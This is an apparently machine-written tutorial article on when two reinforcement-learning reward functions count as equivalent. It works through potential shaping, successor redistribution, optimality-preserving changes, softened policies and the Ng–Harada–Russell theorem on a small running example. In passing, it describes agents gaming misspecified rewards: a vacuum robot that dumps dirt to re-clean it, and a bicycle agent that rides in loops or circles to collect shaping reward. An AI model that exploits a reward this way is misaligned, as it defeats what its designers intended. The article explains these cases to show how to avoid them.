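# Task-Specific and Task-General Equivalence of Reward Models

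## Reward models and what it means for two of them to be equivalent

In reinforcement learning, a computer program (the agent) learns to act so as to collect as much reward as it can. The reward comes from a reward function, a rule that gives a score to each thing that can happen. A reward model is a reward function learned from data rather than written by a programmer. The data are usually examples of good behaviour, or people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. They rarely determine the reward completely, so two reward functions with quite different numbers can fit the same data equally well. Whether the difference matters depends on how the reward will be used, so researchers treat two rewards as equivalent when they give the same result for a given use. A reward for one fixed setting has to meet a much looser standard than a reward that must work in many settings.

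### Sequential decisions and a small example

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has states (the situations an agent can be in), actions, and dynamics, which give the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. It also has a distribution over starting states and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The dynamics, starting-state distribution and discount rate together make up a task. The reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition from state s to next state s′ by action a.

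Many papers drop s′ and write R(s, a). This loses nothing when the dynamics are fixed, because one can replace R(s, a, s′) with its average over the next states. But Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the replacement holds only for the dynamics used to compute that average. Comparisons across several environments should therefore keep s′.

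A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in every state. Following it produces a trajectory, and the return of the trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. Because the dynamics are random, a policy is judged by its expected return, the average over the trajectories it produces. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from s when the first action is a. Under optimal behaviour, these satisfy Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ V\*(s′)], where V\*(s) is the largest Q\*(s, a) over the actions. An action that attains this maximum is optimal, and an optimal policy takes only optimal actions in every state.

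Here is a task with a single decision in it. From the start state the agent can take action a, b or c.

| Action | Next state | Probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | g | 1/2 | 2 |
| a | h | 1/2 | 0 |
| b | m | 1 | 0.6 |
| c | n | 1 | 0 |

The episode then ends, because g, h, m and n are terminal states, and all later rewards are 0. The expected value is ½ · 2 + ½ · 0 = 1 for a, 0.6 for b and 0 for c, so a is optimal. The discount rate doesn't affect these values because there is only one step.

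The numbers in the table are the true reward, which expresses what is wanted. A learner has to recover them from data and may get them wrong. Regret is the true return lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. If the learned reward makes b look best, the agent earns 0.6 instead of 1, so the regret is 0.4. If it makes c look best, the regret is 1. If it makes a look best, the regret is 0, even if its numbers differ from the true ones. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses the same difference in return to decide when an agent has made a mistake that a human should correct.

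Doubling every reward changes the three values to 2, 1.2 and 0, and a is still optimal. A policy that tosses a coin between a and b now earns 1.6 on average instead of 0.8, which is still between the returns of a and b. Expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, so doubling the rewards doubles every policy's expected return and keeps the policies in the same order. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting money in cents instead of dollars.

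### Why rewards come from data, and what the data leave open

Writing a reward by hand is easy when it is a table of four rows, but hard in almost every other case. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where a driver cares about several things and it is difficult to specify exactly how they trade off. A reward that looks plausible can also lead to very bad behavior. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its optimal policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Hand-written rules are still useful, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats learned reward models as a complement to rule-based rewards, not a replacement for them.

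The classic reason to learn a reward rather than copy the expert is Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's remark, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If the road changes, a copied policy is of little help, but an agent with a reward can work out a new policy. However, the data may not support a transferable reward.

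Reward models for language models are the one-step case of this setting. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the episode ends when the response does. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses this setup, with a policy that maps each prompt x to a distribution over responses and a reward r(x, y) for each response y. A higher score means that the raters behind the data would be more likely to prefer that response, as *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the basic template is to collect preferences, fit a reward model and then optimise a policy against it. People also use reward models to rank or select responses, and different errors matter for those uses.

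Small samples and noisy raters cause problems throughout machine learning, but some ambiguity about rewards would remain even with an infinite amount of perfect data. Suppose an expert faces the start state a million times and picks a every time. A learner that assumes the expert acts optimally can conclude only that the expected reward of a is at least as high as that of b and that of c, and another million demonstrations like these would add nothing.

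Many rewards pass this test, including the true reward and the doubled one. A reward that gives a the right value but swaps those of b and c, with 0 for b and 0.6 for c (the "swapped" reward from here on), also passes. So does a reward of 0 everywhere, since every action then ties for best. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy and proposed heuristics for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring a reward that separates the observed policy from the alternatives by the widest margin. Such a heuristic picks out one reward but adds no evidence that it is the true one.

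Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of unidentifiability among the candidates. The doubled reward differs from the true one only in its units, so no experiment of this kind can tell them apart. They call this representational unidentifiability and argue that it is superficial. They also put the zero reward in this category, since any behavior is optimal under it, including the expert's. The swapped reward is an example of experimental unidentifiability, which watching the expert in more environments can remove. For instance, if the dynamics change so that a always leads to h, the expert will pick b, whereas the swapped reward predicts c.

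Comparisons leave a different set of candidate rewards. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard account of such data, the probability that a person prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that larger differences make preferences more reliable. Endless comparisons of the outcomes g, h, m and n would therefore rule out the doubled reward, because people would choose less consistently than it predicts. But they could not detect a constant added to all four rewards. As *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, comparisons within a fixed set of items determine their values only up to such a shift, even when there are enough comparisons to connect all the items. The rewards 2, 0, 0.6, 0 and 5, 3, 3.6, 3 would predict the same choices. Ruling out the doubled reward also depends heavily on the assumption that human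 error follows the Bradley–Terry formula, which real raters may not follow.

### The same output for a given use

Nobody needs to resolve every ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise with one definition. Take the application, that is, whatever someone wants to compute from the reward, and write it as a function g. Its output could be the set of optimal policies, or a ranking, or a single number. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent for that application when

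g(R₁) = g(R₂).

A transformation of the reward that never alters the output of g is a harmless change for that use.

We can describe the data in the same way. Let f be the function that maps a reward to the data it would generate, given unlimited samples. A learner that sees f(R) can end up with any reward that has the same value of f, so the data identify the reward up to changes that leave f(R) the same. The data are good enough for the application when any two rewards that generate the same data also give the same output, that is, when f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

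The candidates from the running example show how much depends on g.

| Reward | Expected values of a, b, c | Optimal action | Order of the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1, 0.6, 0 | a | a, b, c |
| Doubled | 2, 1.2, 0 | a | a, b, c |
| Swapped | 1, 0, 0.6 | a | a, c, b |
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | all three | all tied |

For someone who only wants the optimal policy, the first three rows are equivalent, but the zero reward is not. Skalse and colleagues consider an expert who takes every optimal action with some positive probability. Under the zero reward, that expert would sometimes pick b or c, so a million straight choices of a rule it out. The demonstrations are then sufficient for finding the optimal policy. They are not sufficient for someone who wants the full order of the actions, because the swapped reward fits the data but orders the actions incorrectly. If the application is to decide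 whether a turn at this game is worth an entry fee of 1.5, even the doubled reward fails, since it values the turn at 2 when the true value is 1.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, accept the idea but object that it is all or nothing. A learned reward that ranks b highest gives a loss of 0.4 and one that ranks c highest gives a loss of 1, yet both are "not equivalent" under the definition. They instead assign a loss to each application and consider how large it could be for the worst reward that still fits the data. When the application is to find a good policy, that loss is the regret. The objection seems right, but one still has to know which rewards are equivalent, and so have zero loss, before measuring how far other rewards are from that.

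### One task or many

The function g usually depends implicitly on a task. For example, "the optimal policy" means the optimal policy for particular dynamics, starting states and discount rate. Two rewards are task-specifically equivalent when g gives the same result for both in one such task.

Even within one task, two rewards can be equivalent in different senses. Skalse and Abate distinguish rewards that share their optimal policies from rewards that rank all policies in the same order by expected return, which is a stronger condition. The swapped reward has the right optimal policy but the wrong ordering, which does no harm as long as the agent finds the optimum. Training often stops short of the optimum, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering. An agent that never discovers a, and has to settle for b or c, will lose 0.6 by trusting the swapped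 reward.

Task-general equivalence requires the same result in every task within a stated range. Amin and Singh call two rewards "behaviorally equivalent" if their optimal policies coincide for any set of actions, any dynamics and any discount rate on the same states. The swapped reward fails this test. If the dynamics change so that a always leads to h, the true values become 0, 0.6 and 0, and b is best. The swapped reward leads the agent to choose c, with a regret of 0.6, although its regret was zero in the original task. The doubled reward passes this test under any dynamics.

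People want a reward rather than a copied policy largely so that they can use it in new environments, which requires task-general equivalence. But Skalse and Abate cast doubt on this transferability by proving that, for the standard models of expert behaviour, data from one environment cannot guarantee even the right optimal policies under different dynamics.

Some uses of a learned reward may not need the strict standard. Lazzati and Metelli observe that the intended use is almost always known in advance, and there is much less to learn when the task is known and fixed. Amin and colleagues give an extreme case in which the same task keeps repeating. One demonstration is then enough, because the agent can copy what it saw without knowing the reward.

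The range of tasks needs to be specified, because tasks can differ in more than dynamics and discount rate. Amin and colleagues split the reward into a part that stays with the human across all tasks, such as courtesy towards other drivers, and a part that belongs to the task at hand, such as a bonus for completing a parallel park. An agent with only the bonus might park neatly but box in the neighbouring cars. The agent has to learn the human's part and will then optimise the sum, so they count two versions of the human's part as equivalent only if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment when added to any possible task reward.

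Under this standard, doubling the reward is no longer harmless. Suppose the task adds a bonus of 0.7 for taking b. With the true reward, a is worth 1 and b is worth 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, so the agent should take b. With the doubled reward, a is worth 2 and b is worth 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9, so the agent takes a and loses 0.3, measured by the true reward plus the bonus.

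## Changes that do no harm when the reward serves one fixed task

If an agent will use a learned reward in a single task, with no bonus added, many rewards have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. Some differ from it only in scale. Others provide reward earlier or later, or assign different amounts to different outcomes of the same action. None of these kinds of change includes the others, but they all belong to the larger set of all changes that keep the optimal actions the same.

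### Rescaling and potential shaping

Multiplying the reward by any positive number k is harmless for the same reason as doubling it. The number has to be positive because k = 0 gives the zero reward, and a negative k reverses the ranking of the actions. With k = −1, the values 1, 0.6 and 0 in the running example become −1, −0.6 and 0, so the agent picks c, the worst action under the original reward.

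Adding a constant to every reward can change behaviour when episodes differ in length. If every step earns an extra 1, the agent has a reason to prolong the episode. In the running example, every episode lasts one step, so adding 3 to all four rewards raises the values of a, b and c equally and does no harm.

Potential shaping is a way of adding reward that is safe whatever the length of the episode. Take any function Φ that gives a number, the potential, to each state and is zero at terminal states. Then add

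γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each transition from s to s′. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, credit the method to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved that it preserves the optimal policies.

A small example from Skalse and Abate shows why it works. An agent can go from s₀ straight to s₂, or pass through s₁ on the way. Let Φ be 10 at s₁ and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Shaping then adds 0.9 · 10 = 9 to the step into s₁ and subtracts 10 from the step out of it. The second step comes one period later, so its −10 counts as −9, and the detour is worth exactly what it was before. (The amounts cancel only for the discount rate that went into the shaping term.)

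The same cancellation happens on every trajectory. Over n steps, shaping adds

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The γΦ(s₁) from the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the sum telescopes in this way until only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode has ended, sₙ is terminal and Φ(sₙ) is 0. If it goes on forever, γⁿ shrinks to 0, and so does γⁿΦ(sₙ). In both cases, the return of every trajectory from s₀ falls by exactly Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so no comparison between policies changes. The same argument works from any later state s, where Q(s, a) falls by Φ(s) for every action a.

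The potential has to be zero at terminal states because otherwise the leftover term depends on where the episode ends. In the running example with γ = 0.9, setting Φ(m) = 1 would raise the value of b from 0.6 to 1.5, and b would overtake a. The harmless shift of 3 is a case of potential shaping with Φ equal to −3 at the start and 0 at the terminal states.

Jenner and colleagues also prove the converse, that potential shaping is the only additive change that shifts the discounted returns of all trajectories from the same state by the same amount. Suppose the discounted total of an added reward F depends only on the trajectory's starting state s, and call this total T(s). It equals the added reward for the first step plus the discounted total from the next state s′, so T(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γT(s′). Setting Φ = −T gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping.

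### Moving reward between the outcomes of an action

An added reward can also shift trajectories by different amounts, as long as the shifts average out. Consider a learned reward that pays −4 on g and 6 on h instead of 2 and 0, and agrees with the true reward about b and c. The expected value of a is now

½ · (−4) + ½ · 6 = 1,

the same as before. This "redistributed" reward is badly wrong about the outcomes, since it makes g the worst of the four when it is really the best. But the agent can only choose a, b or c, and has no say in whether a leads to g or h. It makes the same choice as under the true reward.

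Successor redistribution (S′-redistribution in the papers) is any change that keeps the average reward E[R(s, a, S′)] the same for every state and action, where S′ is the random next state. The average depends on the dynamics, so the redistributed reward is harmless only while g and h are equally likely. Transitions with probability 0 don't affect the average, so their rewards can take any value. For example, a learned reward could assign a million to reaching m by action a, because a never leads to m.

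Skalse and colleagues prove that these are exactly the changes that preserve the Q-values. For a given policy, one can rearrange the equation that defines Q as

E[R(s, a, S′)] = Q(s, a) − γ E[Q(S′, A′)],

where A′ is the action that the policy takes in S′. Anyone who knows all the Q-values can compute the average rewards from the right-hand side. Anyone who knows the average rewards can solve for Q, because the equation has only one solution. Two rewards therefore have the same Q-values if and only if they have the same averages. The same is true of the optimal Q-values, which are the Q-values of an optimal policy.

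All this assumes that the agent cares only about expected return. An agent that dislikes risk might score each action by its mean minus a tenth of its variance. Under the true reward, a has variance 1 and scores 0.9, higher than b's 0.6. Under the redistributed reward, a has variance 25 and scores −1.5, so the agent switches to b.

In a task with 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 10 · 4 · 10 = 400 entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Skalse and Abate show that redistribution can vary a reward in |S||A|(|S| − 1) independent directions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and that potential shaping adds another |S|, with no overlap between the two. The reward in this task can therefore change in 360 + 10 = 370 independent directions without affecting any comparison between policies. The remaining 30 directions, three for each state,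 are just enough to record how the four actions in that state compare. Much of this freedom comes from letting the reward depend on the next state, so a reward restricted to the form R(s, a) leaves nothing to redistribute.

### Rewards in states the agent never reaches

Some transitions start from states that the agent can never reach from any of its starting points. Suppose the running example had an extra state u with two actions, and nothing led to u. A learned reward could assign 100 to the wrong action there. This would change the optimal policy, since a policy covers every state, but it would not change the agent's trajectories. Skalse and colleagues therefore treat the rewards of unreachable transitions as free to vary when they are interested in the distribution of trajectories, but not when they are interested in the policy itself. Skalse and Abate avoid the problem by assuming that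 all states are reachable, since unreachable states can be deleted.

Changing the reward in states that the agent could reach, but has no reason to visit, can change which action is best. Suppose m is not terminal, and the episode ends one step later with a true reward of 0. An agent that always picks a never reaches m. But if the learned reward for that last step is x, b is worth 0.6 + 0.9x (again with γ = 0.9), and a stays the best action only if x is below about 0.44. A larger x is still harmless if the learned reward for entering m is low enough. With x = 10, that reward would have to be below −8.

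### Every change that keeps the optimal actions

If only the optimal policy matters, some changes are harmless even though no combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution can produce them. The swapped reward makes one such change by exchanging the values of b and c.

Skalse and colleagues describe the full set with a single condition. Let R₁ be the original reward and R₂ the altered one. The change is optimality-preserving if there is some function Ψ, which gives a number to each state, such that for every state s and action a

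E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R₁.

Ψ acts as a new value function. The left-hand side is what the agent gets under R₂ if it takes action a and then collects the new value of the next state. This total must equal Ψ(s) for actions that were optimal under R₁ and be strictly less than Ψ(s) for all others.

The swapped reward meets the condition if Ψ is 1 at the start and 0 at the terminal states. Action a gives 1, which equals Ψ(start), while b gives 0 and c gives 0.6, both less than Ψ(start). The zero reward does not meet the condition, because Ψ would have to be 0 everywhere for a to reach equality. Then b and c would reach equality too, although they are not optimal under the true reward.

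The set contains exactly those changes that keep the same optimal actions in every state. The proof has two parts.

- Suppose the condition holds. Every state has at least one optimal action under R₁, so the largest value of the left-hand side, over all actions, is equal to Ψ(s). But this is the equation for the optimal value function of R₂, which has only one solution, so Ψ must be that function. The actions that reach equality are therefore the optimal actions under R₂. By the condition, they are also the optimal actions under R₁.
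- Suppose instead that R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal actions. Let Ψ be the optimal value function of R₂. By definition no action gives more than Ψ(s), and the ones that give exactly Ψ(s) are optimal under R₂. They are then optimal under R₁ as well, so the condition holds.

The condition can also be used to build harmless rewards. For any Ψ that is zero at the terminal states, a reward is harmless if the average reward of each optimal action equals Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(S′)] and the average reward of every other action is less than the same expression for that action. In the running example, if Ψ(start) = −3, the reward can be −3 for a, −50 for b and −3.1 for c. This reward looks nothing like the true one, but an agent that optimises it fully will still pick a and have zero regret.

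The earlier changes all meet the condition. If V\* is the optimal value function of the original reward, Ψ is kV\* for scaling by k, V\* − Φ for potential shaping, and V\* for redistribution.

Replacing each reward with its square root, perhaps to shrink large values, can do harm even when the reward serves one fixed task. In the running example, the rewards for the four outcomes stay in the same order, and 0 stays 0. But the value of a becomes ½ · √2, or about 0.71, while the value of b becomes √0.6, or about 0.77. The agent now picks b and loses 0.4 of true return. When outcomes are random, the best choice depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. Skalse and colleagues note that changes that preserve the order of individual rewards do not in general preserve optimal policies.

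### The same optimum or the same ordering

Action a is best under both the redistributed and the swapped reward. The redistributed reward also gives every policy the same expected return as the true reward, so it ranks all policies correctly, whereas the swapped reward puts b and c in the wrong order.

Skalse and Abate give an exact characterisation of both relations for a fixed task:

- Two rewards have the same optimal policies if and only if they differ by an optimality-preserving change.
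- Two rewards have the same policy ordering if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and successor redistribution.

The first result restates the theorem above, and the second answers a question that the 2023 paper left open. People can apply the changes in any order and reach the same set of rewards. For example, shaping a reward and then doubling it gives the same result as doubling it and then shaping it with twice the potential.

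The second list is short because policies can randomise, so a change that keeps the actions in the same order can still reorder the policies. Suppose a is worth 1, b is worth 0.6 and c is worth 0 under the true reward, and an altered reward lowers b to 0.2. The altered reward has the right optimal policy and puts the three actions in the right order. But a policy that picks a with probability 0.6 and c with probability 0.4 has an expected return of 0.6 under both rewards. It ties with "always b" under the true reward but beats it under the altered reward, so the policy ordering is different.

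Any reward with the right policy ordering must keep this tie, which puts b 60% of the way from c to a. The value of c and the positive distance from c to a can still vary. Shifting all three values equally is potential shaping at the start state, and changing the distance is positive scaling. The value of a can also be split between g and h in different ways, which is redistribution. In this small task, the theorem therefore follows from one comparison with a mixture.

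For longer tasks, Skalse and Abate replace the action probabilities with the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often the policy makes each transition, with later transitions discounted. Expected return is still a weighted sum of the rewards, with these discounted frequencies as the weights. They also show that if two rewards give the same policy ordering for one distribution of starting states, they do so for every other, assuming all states are reachable.

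Skalse and Abate prove that, for any dynamics and discount rate, some pair of rewards has the same optimal policies but a different policy ordering, unless the task has only one state and two actions. In that case, every policy is a mixture of the two actions, so knowing which action is better, or that they tie, determines the whole ordering. Whether a user should require the same optimal policies or the same ordering depends on what the reward is for.

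### Softened policies

Many methods do not use a strictly optimal policy. They use a softened one, which gives every action some probability and favours the better ones. A Boltzmann-rational policy chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to

exp(β A\*(s, a)),

where A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) is the optimal advantage. This is 0 for an optimal action, and for any other action it is minus the value lost by taking it. The number β sets how strongly the policy favours good actions.

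An entropy-regularised policy (the papers call it a maximum causal entropy policy) has a similar form but a different origin. It maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness, with weight 1/β. Its probabilities are proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where Q is a "soft" Q-function that replaces the best value at the next state with

(1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s′, a′)),

summed over the actions a′. In the running example the two policies coincide, because there are no later decisions.

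Skalse and colleagues prove that both policies stay the same under potential shaping, successor redistribution and any combination of the two, but under no other changes. With β held fixed, even positive scaling changes the policies. For the rewards already described, the table gives the probabilities of a, b and c at β = 1, rounded to two decimals, next to the two earlier relations. The "compressed" reward is the one that lowers b to 0.2.

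| Reward | Values of a, b, c | Same optimal policy | Same policy ordering | Softened policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1, 0.6, 0 | yes | yes | 0.49, 0.33, 0.18 |
| Shifted by 3 | 4, 3.6, 3 | yes | yes | 0.49, 0.33, 0.18 |
| Redistributed | 1, 0.6, 0 | yes | yes | 0.49, 0.33, 0.18 |
| Doubled | 2, 1.2, 0 | yes | yes | 0.63, 0.28, 0.09 |
| Compressed | 1, 0.2, 0 | yes | no | 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 |
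| Swapped | 1, 0, 0.6 | yes | no | 0.49, 0.18, 0.33 |

A softened policy is sensitive to more changes than an optimal policy because its probabilities depend on how far apart the actions' values are, not only on which action has the highest value. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of a and b is β times the difference in their values. If b is not the best action, lowering its value from 0.6 to 0.2 doesn't change an optimal policy, but it makes a softened policy choose b less often.

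The Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. Shaping lowers Q\* and V\* by the same amount in each state, and redistribution changes neither, so both preserve the advantages and the action probabilities. Conversely, the action probabilities and β determine every advantage, because the most likely action has advantage 0 and the log-ratios give the rest. If two rewards R₁ and R₂ have the same advantages, shaping R₁ with the potential Φ = V₁\* − V₂\* gives a reward with the same Q-values as R₂. By the earlier result, this shaped reward can differ from R₂ only by redistribution.

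The argument is much the same for the entropy-regularised policy. Subtracting Φ(s′) from every soft Q-value in state s′ also subtracts Φ(s′) from the logarithm expression above, so a shaping term has the same effect in the soft equation as in the ordinary one.

The advantages also show how much an optimality-preserving change can alter. For a, b and c they are 0, −0.4 and −1 under the true reward but 0, −1 and −0.4 under the swapped one. This example contradicts Skalse and Abate's statement, in one of their supporting proofs, that optimality-preserving changes keep all the advantages equal. The error doesn't affect the result, since the proof only needs the optimal actions to agree.

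Scaling is a special case because β can undo it. Doubling the reward has the same effect on a softened policy as doubling β, so doubling the reward and halving β leaves the policy unchanged. In entropy-regularised training, the scale of the reward therefore sets how much reward the agent will give up for randomness. A change in the policy can raise or lower the true reward it earns. A softened policy based on the true reward earns about 0.69, while one based on the doubled reward earns 0.80 on the original scale, because the larger scale pushes it closer to always choosing a. A softened policy based on the swapped reward earns only 0.60, although a fully optimal agent would lose nothing from the swap.

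## Changes that do no harm when the reward must work in many environments

Positive scaling and potential shaping are harmless under any dynamics, while redistribution and most other optimality-preserving changes can do harm when the dynamics change. However, shaping depends on the discount rate, and scaling matters when someone adds the learned reward to another reward.

In the original running example, where a reaches g half the time, every reward in the table below leads the agent to the right action. The last three columns show how much true return the agent loses if it optimises the same reward in a new task.

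| Reward | Rewards for g, h, m, n | a reaches g with probability 0.9 | a reaches g with probability 0.2 | a is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 4, 0, 1.2, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted by 3 | 5, 3, 3.6, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redistributed | −4, 6, 0.6, 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Compressed | 2, 0, 0.2, 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Swapped | 2, 0, 0, 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When a reaches g with probability 0.9, its true value is 0.9 · 2 = 1.8. The redistributed reward values it at 0.9 · (−4) + 0.1 · 6 = −3.0, so the agent picks b and earns 0.6, a loss of 1.2. When the probability is 0.2, a is worth only 0.4 and b becomes the best action. The redistributed reward now overrates a, at 4.0. The compressed reward has the right value for a but values b at only 0.2, so the agent picks a under both rewards. The swapped reward always had the wrong values for b and c, and the agent loses 0.6 once a is no longer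 the best action.

Each of these three faulty rewards also causes no loss in at least one new task, so success in one new environment is weak evidence that a reward will work in another.

### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

Programmers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in this practice to extra rewards that are not potential shaping.

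Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example in which a bicycle can ride along four positions in a row. Each step earns −1, and the step from the last position to the goal earns 100, with no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the last position, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the bicycle can collect reward forever by riding back and forth. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

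Potential shaping avoids the problem by subtracting 3 for each step away from the goal. The potentials along the row are −9, −6, −3 and 0, with 0 at the goal. A step forward and a step back then give a total reward of −2, as they did originally. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state the general rule that, without discounting, the added reward should sum to zero around every closed loop.

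The theorem is about adding a reward F(s, a, s′) to the original reward R while the states, actions and discount rate γ stay fixed.

- If F is potential shaping, then R and R + F have the same optimal policies for every R and every dynamics.
- If F is anything else, then R and R + F have different optimal policies for some R and some dynamics.

The sum in the previous section already proves the first part. The shaping terms cancel along every trajectory, whatever its probability, so the argument works for any dynamics. As Klassen notes, shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, because it lowers the value of every policy in state s by the same Φ(s). For example, a policy whose value was 0.1 below the optimum remains 0.1 below it.

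For the second part, we assume that F never changes the optimal policies, whatever R and the dynamics are. When R is zero, every policy is optimal, and every policy must stay optimal after F is added. All policies are therefore equally good under F alone, in every environment. We can then work out the form of F by choosing suitable environments.

- Let two actions a and a′ both lead from s to s′ with certainty. They tie only if F(s, a, s′) = F(s, a′, s′). So F cannot depend on the action, and F(s, s′) is enough to describe it.
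- Let one action lead from s straight to a terminal state e. Let another lead to s′, from which every action leads to e. These two routes tie only if F(s, e) = F(s, s′) + γF(s′, e).

Now define Φ(s) = −F(s, e), with Φ(e) = 0. The last equation becomes F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping.

So if F is not shaping, it must break one of these ties. This does no damage while the true reward is zero, because every option is then equally good. But if F favours one option by d, we can choose a true reward that makes the other option better by d/2. F outweighs this true reward, so the agent takes the worse option and loses d/2.

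Doubling the reward never changes the optimal policies, even though it amounts to adding F = R, which is not usually shaping. The theorem doesn't rule out such scaling, because it requires the same F to be safe for every original reward, and scaling adds a different F to each. Adding the true reward of the running example to some other reward does not double that other reward, and it can change which actions are best.

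### Conditions, and what happens with partial knowledge

In endless tasks, the first part of the theorem needs a discount rate below 1 and a bounded potential. With finitely many states every potential is bounded, but with infinitely many states the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) may not shrink to zero. Suppose an agent can stay in room 0 forever or walk down an endless corridor of rooms 1, 2, 3, …, and let γ = 0.9 and Φ(n) = (1/0.9)ⁿ. The shaping term is −0.1 for every step spent in room 0 and 0 for every step down the corridor. Shaping therefore adds a discounted total of −1 to staying and 0 to leaving, which changes how the two options compare.

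Without discounting, Klassen requires a terminal state with no further rewards, which every policy eventually reaches with probability 1. (A strict version of the bicycle example would therefore give every ride a very small chance of ending at each step.)

The proof above also assumes that an action could take the agent from any state straight to the end. More generally, the original theorem requires that any transition might be possible. Designers usually know that some transitions are impossible. For example, an agent in a grid can move only between neighbouring squares, even if nobody knows where the walls are. If the reward has to work only in environments with such limits, more changes might in principle be harmless.

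Jenner and colleagues prove that knowing which transitions are impossible, but nothing about the probabilities of the others, usually doesn't make any other changes safe. Potential shaping is still the only added reward that is safe for every R, provided that the environment has what they call distinguishing actions. This means that whenever the agent can go from s to either s′ or s″, one action can lead to s′ and a different action can lead to s″. A grid in which different actions can lead to different neighbours satisfies this.

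Their proof, which does not need a shortcut to the end, takes any two endless trajectories from the same state and builds an environment in which the agent can follow either one with certainty. Since all policies are equally good under F, the discounted total of F must be the same along both trajectories. The total therefore depends only on the starting state, so F must be shaping by the result in the previous section.

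More changes can be harmless when the agent lacks distinguishing actions. Suppose an agent's only action in the start state leads to g or h and ends the episode. The rewards for g and h can then take any values, because the agent has no decision to make.

Jenner and colleagues also show that, in this setting, a change that preserves the optimal policies also preserves the policy ordering. If F is safe for every reward and all possible dynamics, then every policy has the same expected return under F. Adding F therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the ordering stays the same.

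One can also check whether a given F is shaping without finding the potential. If F is shaping, then F(first step) + γF(second step) is the same for any two two-step routes with the same first and last states. Jenner and colleagues prove that the converse holds if any two transitions out of a state can meet in a common state one step later. In a test where the true reward is known, F would be the learned reward minus the true one, after putting them on the same scale.

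### Why redistributed rewards do not transfer

The redistributed reward in the table is only one of many that fit the original task. Let x and y be the learned rewards when a leads to g and h. In the original task they need to satisfy only ½x + ½y = 1. If a now reaches g with probability ½ + ε, its learned value becomes

(½ + ε)x + (½ − ε)y = 1 + ε(x − y).

The original task fixes the average of x and y but not their difference, so the learned value of a in the new task can be any number. For example, if a reaches g with probability 0.9, its learned value is 100 when x = 124.75 and y = −122.75.

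Skalse and colleagues prove this for any number of states and actions. For any reward, any old and new dynamics, and any target value L(s, a) for each state and action, some redistribution of the reward is harmless under the old dynamics but has an expected value of exactly L(s, a) under the new dynamics, wherever the two dynamics differ.

The proof requires solving two linear equations for each state and action. The first keeps the average under the old probabilities unchanged, and the second sets the average under the new probabilities to L(s, a). Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

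If the dynamics of the old and new environments differ for every state and action, then for any policy, some redistribution makes it optimal in the new environment. It is enough to set L(s, a) to 1 for the actions the policy takes and to 0 for all others. A learner that sees only an expert's policy in the old environment, or anything else computed from the Q-values there, cannot rule this reward out, because redistribution leaves those Q-values unchanged.

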